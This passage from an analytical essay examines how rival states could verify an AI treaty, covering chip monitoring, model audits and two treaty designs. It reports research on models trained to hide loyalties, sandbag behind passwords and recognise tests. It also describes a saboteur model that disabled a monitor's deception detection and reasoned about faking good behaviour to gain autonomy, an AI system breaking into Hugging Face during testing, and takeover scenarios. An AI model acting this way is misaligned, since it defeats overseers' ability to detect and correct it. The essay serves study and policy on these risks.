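The methods available soonest are either intrusive or unreliable, while those that would reveal least need the most development. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based methods and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress on many problems. Scher and Thiergart reach a similar view of the technology but are more hopeful about agreements, because physical access can often substitute for it. This works technically, but it returns the parties to the political argument of 1963, when the side that needed more access was asking for what the other side most feared to give.

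### The pilots

Two groups are testing parts of this on real hardware. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* (2026), the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation by the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but gives no results. Amodo is also working on power analysis, tap design and memory wipes.

The other group is Lucid Computing, a start-up. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on a cluster of H100 servers that runs real jobs at a government-funded research institute. The institute supplies a red team, which tries to defeat the equipment. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides agree on the rules for publication before testing starts. According to Amodo, the red team publishes its failures as well as its successes. Lucid's account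 contains no results either. Lucid also offers researchers free space at a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, where it has installed one cabinet but does not guarantee any GPUs.

The European pilot is in principle the more informative of the two, because people with an interest in breaking the system decide how to attack it. Kimpson's experiment had no such opponent. Amodo's rack could be used to measure more basic things, such as how much the equipment slows the chips and how often recomputation produces a mismatch when the operator has been honest. Without that rate, the parties cannot know how many mismatches should alarm them. Neither pilot can show whether guards could secure hundreds of buildings, or whether the equipment would withstand a national intelligence agency that had practised on a copy.

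Researchers have some encouraging results for separate parts of a verification system, but none yet for the complete system. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres start up again under supervision.

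An inspector can confirm that a data centre is shut down, but cannot yet confirm that a working one is only answering customers' questions and not training a model. A verifiable pause in training would therefore also have to stop much work that nobody wants to ban. Poor instruments had the opposite effect on the 1963 nuclear test ban, which was narrower because it left out underground tests.

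## Checking the model itself

A complete record of a data centre's computing shows how much computation went into a model, but not what the model learned. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 outline of verification methods, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. Compute is a much worse guide to a model's loyalties. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to lean subtly towards Russia's interests in policy discussions and not to admit it when asked. One of their training methods used 6,000 sample conversations. If each conversation was 2,000 tokens long, that training took about 5 × 10^18 operations. One modern chip could do that in about three and a half hours, which is too little computing for an audit of a million chips to detect.

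An agreement that only caps compute can ignore such changes, but several other kinds of agreement cannot:

- a list of permitted models, because somebody has to decide which models are safe enough to go on it
- a rule like those OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in November, which would hold back very capable models until they have adequate safeguards
- a promise that each side's AI systems will refuse to help violate treaties, which Scher and Thiergart suggest
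- the use of AI inspectors, which neither side would accept if they might be secretly loyal to the other.

A test can support such an agreement only if the tested model is the one in use, the result is authentic, and the test reveals the property the agreement covers. Engineers know in principle how to establish the model's identity and the result's authenticity, but nobody yet knows how to test reliably for safety or loyalty.

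### The right model and an authentic result

Scher and Thiergart's main method uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data from outsiders. The two sides first agree on the test program, so the owner cannot quietly substitute an easier one. The chip computes a hash of the model's weights and of the code that runs the model, and signs it with a secret key. When the model is deployed, the chips that run it produce a hash in the same way. If the hashes match, the inspector knows that the tested model is the one in use, without having seen its weights. To tie the model to a declared training run, the inspector can repeat part of the run and check that it ends in weights with the same hash.

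All this depends on the security of the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that it could yet withstand a government. Nvidia's version also worked on only one GPU at a time then. They thought the method would take one to four years to develop. Cruder methods are available in the meantime. Inspectors can watch the developer run the tests or repeat a sample themselves. If the model is open to the public, an evaluator can also repeat the tests on the public version and compare the scores.

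Developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and any modification changes the hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure version history that would show how far the released model departs from the tested one. But a small change in a model's weights can change its behaviour in important ways. Sheshadri and colleagues created all their hidden behaviours by training small add-ons to a finished model. Requiring a new test after every change would be safer.

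Matching hashes cannot rule out a second, undeclared model. Ruling one out requires a full accounting of compute. Intelligence agencies could also look for such a model's effects on the economy, but Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect.

### Searching for hidden objectives

In 2025 Anthropic ran an "auditing game" to test whether people could discover a model's hidden objective. Researchers trained the model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring system used in training, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

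One technique from that work makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. When writing as the user, the model may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes automated auditors that Anthropic later built and tried on the same game. But the original game included no harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it could not show how often auditors would accuse an honest developer.

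Anthropic's test of its own pre-release audit had a better result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, and added two harmless versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur switched off the monitor's ability to detect deception. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five correctly, which random guessing would do once in 32 attempts on average. The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when summarising thousands of transcripts.

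An inspector from a rival state would face a harder task. Anthropic had not trained these sabotaging models to hide. They also behaved mostly normally outside the company's own work, so an auditor without realistic examples of that work would have struggled to tell them from the harmless models. A foreign inspector would have to ask for those examples, which are sensitive.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to hide 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and loyalty to Russia. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, and made one model for each combination, 56 in all. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

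| Models | Investigator's method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| All 56 | Best tool: a helper model writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Easiest group | Best tool | 86.6% |
| Hardest group | Average of all methods | 22.2% |

In the earlier example with G = 10 and C = 5, deterrence requires a detection rate above 67 percent. With the best tool, the investigator exceeded that rate only for the two groups of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, at 86.6 and 82.6 percent. A state that wanted to hide a loyalty would choose the training that made it hardest for auditors to detect. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. But ten guesses is generous, and every model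 had a secret, so the investigator never had to decide whether a model had one.

The experiment also tested interpretability tools, which examine or alter activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In the easiest group, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four points. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into recognisable concepts. In one model, it detected concepts related to AI governance, which helped the investigator identify a hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. But two tools that used only the model's text found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

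### Concealed abilities

If an agreement limits what models can do, an owner may want a model to perform below its true ability on the test. Researchers call this sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. With 160 person-hours, the auditors caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models.

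If audits had those error rates, a developer would be better off cheating, because the auditors accused every honest model and only half of the dishonest ones. Five models are too few to establish error rates, but the set-up is closer to the treaty case than Anthropic's audit was, because the builders were trying to fool the evaluators, as a government breaking a treaty would.

The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest failures. The auditors also used probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the harmless models' double negatives also triggered them.

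In a second round, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single worked example of a correct answer restored a sandbagger's full performance, and the auditors identified the one they had missed earlier. But the same training also raised the scores of some harmless models, and the auditors still misclassified three of the five.

This is more encouraging than it looks for an agreement that limits capability, because inspectors need to know how capable a model is, not whether it was hiding anything. They could give every model a little training and count only its score afterwards. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training for now, but warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. The training also requires a correct example. In the experiment, a stronger model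 supplied it, but the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to draw on, and people may be unable to write an example for a task that is beyond them.

Capability tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it cannot. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails may lack it, may be concealing it, or may need a better prompt. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

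### Models that recognise tests

Random checks of a data centre's records work because the owner cannot predict which ones the inspector will choose. Random tests of a model lose this advantage if the model can tell a test from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real situations. If it cannot recognise tests, 300 realistic ones have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. If it recognises 90 percent of them and behaves well in those, only the other 30 can expose it, and the chance falls to 26 percent. The chance is zero if it recognises all the tests and behaves well in them.

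One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs reasoned this way when a supposed employee demanded that it release another AI model without authorisation. It considered whether the request was a trap, noted that refusing in a test might win it more autonomy for real sabotage later, and refused. The auditor could read this because the saboteur wrote its reasoning down.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined represented tests and real use differently in at least some of its layers. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

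Anthropic uses interpretability tools to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the tools linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The essay *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives these figures and objects that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the effect could go either way, since a model may behave well because it knows it is in a test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

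Interpretability has been useful here. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to reconstruct them from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but did not mention it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these cases by other methods.

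Auditors will need such tools more as models put less of their reasoning into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, Anthropic, 3 December 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model can therefore pass a test without deceiving anyone and still behave badly in situations that neither its training nor the test covered.

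### What the owner would have to reveal

Deeper inspection usually requires the owner to reveal more:

| What inspectors can do | What it has achieved | What the owner may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the model | Found 35.5% of hidden behaviours | What the model can do |
| Have the model continue any text, or write the start of its answer for it | Found up to 58.0% | Traces of the training data |
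| Train the model on worked examples | Restored sandbaggers to full performance | The weights, or control over a modified copy |
| Read the activations | Mixed results on hidden behaviours, but exposed unspoken awareness of tests | The weights, unless the tools run in a secure environment |

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a leader that handed them to a rival would give away much of its lead. The most successful tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment did not need the weights, which is good news for treaty designers. But those tools depend on what a model writes, and if models continue to do more of their reasoning without words, inspectors will increasingly need access to the activations.

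Evaluators also have information to protect. A developer that learns the test questions can train its model to answer them. A serious test of whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon may also reveal what the testing government knows about such weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give this as a risk of joint work on evaluations.

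A trusted execution environment can protect both sides when the test is a fixed set of questions. A real audit is less predictable because the auditor follows up leads and invents new tests, and both sides would find it hard to approve all that code in advance. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors work in a guarded data centre that both sides trust. They also suggest that the two governments jointly build an AI evaluator, which would examine the weights and report only its conclusion. But each government would first have to confirm that the evaluator had no hidden loyalty, and auditors can't yet do that.

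### Whether rivals could rely on interpretability

Interpretability is attractive for a treaty because it might replace blunt limits. If inspectors could reliably read a model's aims, each side could let the other run very powerful systems and object only to the dangerous ones. Both sides would give up much less than under a cap on all large-scale training. Partial reliability might also be enough if both sides mainly want reassurance, as in a stag hunt.

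Rivals could also develop the tools together without showing each other their best models. Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification research may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. They cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because both countries benefited and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their 56 models, so American and Chinese researchers can already compare auditing tools on the same targets.

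But a treaty needs tools that work against a government that has practised evading them. If rivals develop the tools together, each can train its own models to defeat them, and the drop in success on models trained more strongly not to confess suggests how effective that could be. Scher and Thiergart say that an agreement on AI systems' behaviour should not rely on current evaluations, partly because developers are likely to corrupt them. MIRI adds that in 2026 capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

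The leading interpretability teams have also become less ambitious. Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on more immediate problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, according to Lindsey. Both teams now put less effort into the kind of understanding that would let a government rule out a hidden aim. Complete understanding may still be possible, and practical tools may prove more useful to inspectors.

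Even developers with full access to their models can be surprised by them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. According to Jake Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face during a test that summer, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. A foreign inspector would see less than these companies did, and the inspected government might be trying to mislead the inspector.

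For an agreement between rival states, the sceptics have the better case at present. Auditors have caught sabotaging models that made no effort to hide, but have done much worse against models trained to conceal something. This evidence comes from a few artificial models, most of them based on Llama 3.3 70B, and auditing may improve quickly as AI auditors get stronger. Rivals therefore have good reason to work on auditing tools together now, before an agreement depends on them.

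### Commitments that model checks can support

| Commitment | Can it rest on model checks today? |
|---|---|
| The model in service is the one that evaluators tested | Yes, where inspectors have enough access to compare hashes or rerun samples |
| A model that passes a set capability test gets extra safeguards | Partly: a pass proves the ability, but a fail does not prove its absence |
| No model exceeds a set level of capability | No, because declared models may sandbag and others may be undeclared |
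| A model has no hidden loyalty and is safe without supervision | No, because audits miss too much and a model may recognise the test |

For now, the last two commitments have to rely on compute limits. These can restrict how capable a state's models become, though they are less effective as training methods improve. Keeping models weaker can also reduce the damage a hidden flaw would do, but compute limits cannot show that a model is loyal or safe.

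Tests can still be useful alongside such a limit. If a test reveals a dangerous ability, the parties have good evidence for tightening the limit. A reassuring result is much weaker evidence for relaxing it, because the owner may have trained the model to produce that result. Negotiators should therefore choose a limit they would accept even if every reassuring result turned out to be wrong.

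## Two treaty designs

Methods for checking chips are further along than methods for checking models, so the most detailed plans for a treaty between the United States and China rely mainly on checking chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes letting development continue slowly and in public, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Its authors call this Plan A.

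### A halt to development

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that other states join, and to deny AI chips to those that stay out. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the agreement day to day.

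The main limit is on the number of operations used to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 operations | Banned |

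Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the ceiling allows, and training Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as many. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using these models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They set the ceiling low because one that proved too high might be impossible to correct.

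For a training run in the middle band, the developer must show the technical body all its code and training data. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause. This lets the United States and China veto each other's medium-sized projects and see closely how they work. Such disclosure is acceptable mainly because the runs are small and use only methods from an approved list, so they should reveal few secrets. The technical body could also make exceptions for specialised systems such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

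### Gathering the chips

The training limit works only if governments know where the chips are. The draft covers any linked or co-located group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to find these groups, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could destroy chips only under supervision, since a state might otherwise hide chips and report them as scrapped. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

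Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because, even on optimistic assumptions, a group that size would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Larger groups that a state fails to declare are a greater problem. The table combines the authors' views on how easy such sites are to find with training times worked out from the same assumptions:

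| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Ease of finding them | Time to reach the 10^24 limit | Time to match Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 4 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 15 months |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 12 years |

A site that intelligence agencies might well miss could therefore break the legal limit in under two weeks, but it would need more than a year to match one of the largest models of 2024. Verification can only partly enforce the limit, but it is much better at preventing what the treaty is meant to prevent, as long as training methods do not improve.

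Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the declared chips, because chips cannot yet report their own use securely enough. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within 12 hours. The number of sites may be manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that another party finds suspicious. But the Executive Council approves these inspections and takes its proactive decisions by consensus, which could let either power block an inspection of itself. Negotiators would need to change that wording. The draft at least leaves each government free to gather its own intelligence.

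Scher and colleagues accept that no government will sign all of this soon. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding more demanding commitments as political support grows. States could also gather their chips in stages. For example, they might declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would suit intelligence agencies that are still learning to find the smaller sites, but it would also give a state more time to hide chips.

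### Why research is harder to check

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if research continued, one chip would do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. After about three years and four months, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B without exceeding the legal limit. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

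The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or weaken the treaty's verification. The authors dislike this ban and want to keep it narrow, but they see no other way to keep a limit on computation effective.

Inspectors can count chips, which are expensive, come from a few factories, use a lot of electricity and carry serial numbers. A better training method may be a few pages of mathematics tested on a small number of permitted chips. That leaves inspectors nothing to count, and banned research can look much like permitted research. Work on biological weapons has the same two features, which is why the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A method is also easier to keep than a weapon, because its inventor will still remember it.

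The list of approved methods gives inspectors one piece of physical evidence. If a declared training run uses a method that is not on the list, somebody has probably done banned research. But this catches only people who use their discovery where inspectors can see it. The technical body could also test the medium-sized models that developers train legally. If those models became more capable without using more computation, the body could lower the limits immediately and keep them lower for up to 30 days without the Council's approval.

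For everything else, the draft relies on intelligence, whistleblowers, and interviews with researchers. It promises whistleblowers protection and incentives, and the technical body would keep protected channels for their reports, including those about undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, with about one disclosure per 400,000 person-years of work. A covert AI project with 500 researchers would need a rate 800 times higher to produce its first disclosure within a year, on average. AI researchers may be more willing to speak, since many already fear the technology and can understand the whole project's purpose. But an international body's promise of protection means little to researchers whose own government runs the project,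 unless they and their families can leave the country.

A low chance of detecting secret research matters less while the chip rules hold, because a secret method is of little use to a state that lacks the chips to exploit it. In the deterrence condition, the chip rules keep down G, the gain from an undetected violation. The research ban keeps small hidden groups of chips from becoming dangerous. If either set of rules fails badly, the other soon becomes inadequate.

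The draft has also become dated since November 2025. It concentrates on training and warns that if AI can substantially automate AI research, governments will also have to restrict the running of models, by more invasive means. A year later, METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this point is close. Counting skilled people is also less informative when AI agents can do part of their work.

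### Slowing development in the open

Plan A is a story about a deal that the United States and China make in 2029. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal and predicts only its consequences. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, explained the reasoning in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

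The deal bans any "intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve their successors, but lets ordinary progress continue. Its central rule is total research transparency. Every data centre that trains leading models publishes its model designs, its training methods and a record of what it is doing. Data centres that serve customers keep their work private, and the models' weights stay secret. Each country regulates its own companies, but everybody can see what the others allow.

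Kokotajlo prefers this to ordinary audits because a company that auditors visit monthly could misbehave for up to a month before the next visit. A few auditors may also fail to recognise dangerous work that a company describes as safety research. If the records are public and current, rival companies and foreign governments can examine them immediately, and rivals have a strong motive to report anything alarming, so detection is about as fast as it can be. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought that a more normal form of auditing would probably be enough.

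The leading companies would lose an enormous amount through disclosure, since they would give their methods to everyone. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese intelligence has probably stolen most of them already, though he concedes there is little public information about this. The plan is also meant to make the secrets less valuable by banning the race in which they would be decisive. The ban protects the leader while the deal lasts, but if the deal collapses, the laggards keep everything they have learned. Kokotajlo thinks transparency is probably the part of the plan that governments are least likely to adopt.

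He suggests that each side could instead send an AI auditor to examine the other's private records. The auditor would report only whether it found a violation, and its device would then be destroyed. This resembles Cankaya's sealed room, and nobody has yet built a version that rival states could trust.

In the unofficial *Executive summary* of Plan A, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training stops. After long negotiations, training resumes under the transparency rules. In Kokotajlo's account, the halt lasts about six months. Meanwhile, engineers fit existing data centres with equipment that limits those centres to running finished models, and companies build new centres for training. A second halt comes in the late 2030s, when AI matches top human experts and researchers need time to learn how to control anything stronger.

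Plan A estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare. It expects the initial verification hardware to cost less than $10 billion in total, and the equipment in each new centre to add 0.1 to 1 percent to its price, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion centre. Its cost estimate assumes that engineers reach the most ambitious version of Cankaya's cost target, and no full-scale system exists to test it. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be small compared with what companies already spend on data centres.

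### The covert project

The obvious way to cheat is to leave some chips undeclared. The AI Futures Project modelled a covert Chinese state project using smuggled chips at a hidden site, and estimated its power needs and rate of progress. It concluded that the covert project would fall behind public ones because it would have so little compute.

Kokotajlo also argues more generally that if a covert project with a tiny share of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, which have nearly all the rest, could do it in a few months. Anyone who fears a small covert project should therefore fear the present race even more. If progress instead depends heavily on large amounts of compute, cheating is slow and an agreement is easier to enforce.

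This is a good argument for having an agreement, but it does not show how strict the agreement can safely be, because the public projects are not racing under Plan A. Suppose research speed grows with the square root of compute. A covert project with 1 percent of the total compute would then move at about a tenth of the speed that the other 99 percent could reach, so it would keep up with the public projects if the deal slowed them to a tenth of their full speed. If speed were instead proportional to compute, the deal could slow the public projects almost a hundredfold before the covert project could keep up. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

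Kokotajlo answers that governments can adjust the pace of the public projects to stay ahead of any covert project they suspect, which a complete halt does not allow. He concedes that the covert project would probably copy much of its progress from the public ones, so speeding up the public projects would help it too. Plan A restricts new methods more tightly than new chips because a covert project can copy a published method but not a data centre.

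The search for hidden chips therefore has a different goal under each design. Scher and colleagues say that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which makes sense when everyone else has stopped. Under Plan A, the share of chips that are hidden matters more, because a hidden project has to progress faster than others that are still continuing. A fixed number of hidden chips becomes less of a threat as the number of declared chips grows.

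The 99 percent figure describes where the chips are, not whether governments would or could declare them all. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute. Many of these chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres, but Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where they all are. If so, it could not prove its good faith, and the US government would suspect a secret project. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

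If China's declaration omitted 100,000 of the smuggled chips, it would leave out about 5 percent of the country's compute. In one place, those chips would draw about 140 megawatts and be ten times as numerous as the smallest group that Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find. Scattered chips would be harder to find but also much harder to use together. Both designs could probably detect a single large covert project, but neither could rule out small ones.

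### Mutually assured compute destruction

Because Plan A lets companies keep building data centres, a breakdown of the deal becomes more dangerous every year. The researcher Tom Davidson compares the accumulated chips to dry tinder. In Kokotajlo's example, companies that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, because they would have many more chips.

Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that how serious this is depends on what would have happened without a deal. If the present race already has a 99 percent chance of ending in extinction, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10 percent and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a sudden explosion, the accumulated chips could cause one and make an AI takeover much more likely.

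Plan A's remedy is to let the United States and China destroy each other's newest computers. If the deal fails, both sides should then end up with roughly the computing power they had before it. Engineers could design the new chips to stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. Or each side could build its new data centres in a third country within the other's reach, such as Mongolia for American centres and Canada for Chinese ones. The rival could then seize the centres without attacking their owner's homeland, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips before they were captured. Kokotajlo would use both methods, because some governments will distrust the technical one and others will dislike putting their data centres abroad.

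The threat resembles the one in MAIM, but both sides consent to it and know in advance what they would lose. This design also shortens the response time, which matters if breakout could take only a month. A government that only has to stop sending a code might be able to respond fast enough.

It is less clear that anyone would carry out the threat. A country that destroys its rival's computers must expect to lose its own, and that loss grows as its economy depends more on AI. Under the rule used earlier for sabotage, a state that would lose more by acting has to be surer of the danger before it acts. If the harm to be prevented is 100 and the loss from acting rises from 10 to 60, the required probability rises from 10 to 60 percent. A violator could exploit this by doing something dangerous whose purpose is open to dispute.

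Kokotajlo says the high cost is deliberate, because governments should not destroy data centres over a quarrel about tariffs. They would handle smaller alarms through ordinary diplomacy. He admits that a country confident in its own safety work might call the others' bluff and go ahead, but he thinks even this would be better than the present race, because researchers would have had several more years to prepare. That seems right if researchers make real progress on safety in those years, but if the main result is more chips, Davidson's objection still applies.

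Davidson would instead ban new data centres and let software improve. If the deal broke down, companies would have to build the centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own plan for three reasons. First, governments can destroy a data centre but not an algorithm that developers already know. Second, new methods are more likely than extra chips to upset existing safety techniques. Third, spare compute would let developers use safer designs that are less efficient. Davidson's version also complicates verification. Inspectors can easily see whether anyone is building a large data centre, but every improvement in software reduces the number of chips a covert project needs.

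### Evidence that leaders ignore

Monitoring instruments can only give officials a reason to act. Critics of Plan A point out that in the plan's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works but the people in charge explain away the findings.

Kokotajlo agrees that the plan's most likely failure is regulators approving a dangerous system they wrongly believe is safe, most probably in the first years, when they have the least experience. He replies that public records would let rival companies argue against an approval, much as opposing lawyers do in court, and that slower progress gives regulators time to learn. He also argues that every plan that ends in superintelligence requires somebody to judge whether a system is safe, so people who do not trust regulators to do this should support a complete shutdown.

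The reply is a better answer to the worry that governments will fail to understand evidence of a violation than to the worry that they will be reluctant to disclose it. Britain and the United States understood the proof of the Soviet germ-weapons programme but kept it private to protect relations with Gorbachev. A government whose economy depends on its rival's cooperation would face similar pressure to stay quiet.

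The MIRI draft leaves less to judgment, because whether a training run used more than 10^24 operations is a question of fact. But someone still has to punish violations, and the states most able to commit them run the Council. In practice, each would have to act alone against the other's violations, first with diplomacy and sanctions and then by disrupting the other's project.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, with people playing governments, companies and AIs. Most begin a few months before AI research becomes fully automated. The American and Chinese players have quite often agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped or gone rogue. Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that agreements that look impossible now may become possible in a crisis. The pattern also suggests that leaders may wait for a disaster before acting on the evidence.

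About ten other games began with both countries already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, the governments capped compute without requiring transparency. Safety research made little progress over several years, and then a new US administration lifted the cap and misaligned AIs took over. A handful of role-playing exercises is weak evidence, but these players could have verified the cap perfectly and still lost, because they used the time poorly.

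### If there is no deal

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives for the United States:

| Plan | What the United States does | Does it make a deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slows development under full research transparency | Yes |
| B | Spends its lead on safety and also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage | No |
| C | Spends its lead on modest safety rules that cost it no more than a few months | No |
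| D | Lets its companies race | No |
| S | Shuts down AI development | Yes |

In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States may try to negotiate first, but the talks fail because it will not let China verify American compliance, which China finds unacceptable. In 1963, by contrast, the Soviet Union was the side that resisted inspection. Better instruments for inspecting China would therefore not be enough to produce an agreement. The United States would have to accept inspection of its own companies, whose secrets are the most valuable.

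Plan S is close to the MIRI draft, though the draft would let people keep using existing models. Kokotajlo's main objection to a complete shutdown is that it probably would not last. He also fears that a covert project would eventually overtake a world that had stopped developing AI, and he does not want to give up the benefits of AI. He might support Plan S instead if he came to believe that governments could keep such an agreement for decades.

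In July, Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance that governments would adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, though Lawfare reports that he has since changed his estimate. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even with Plan A in place. He expects the actual outcome to be worse than Plan A, and thinks that under present conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people.

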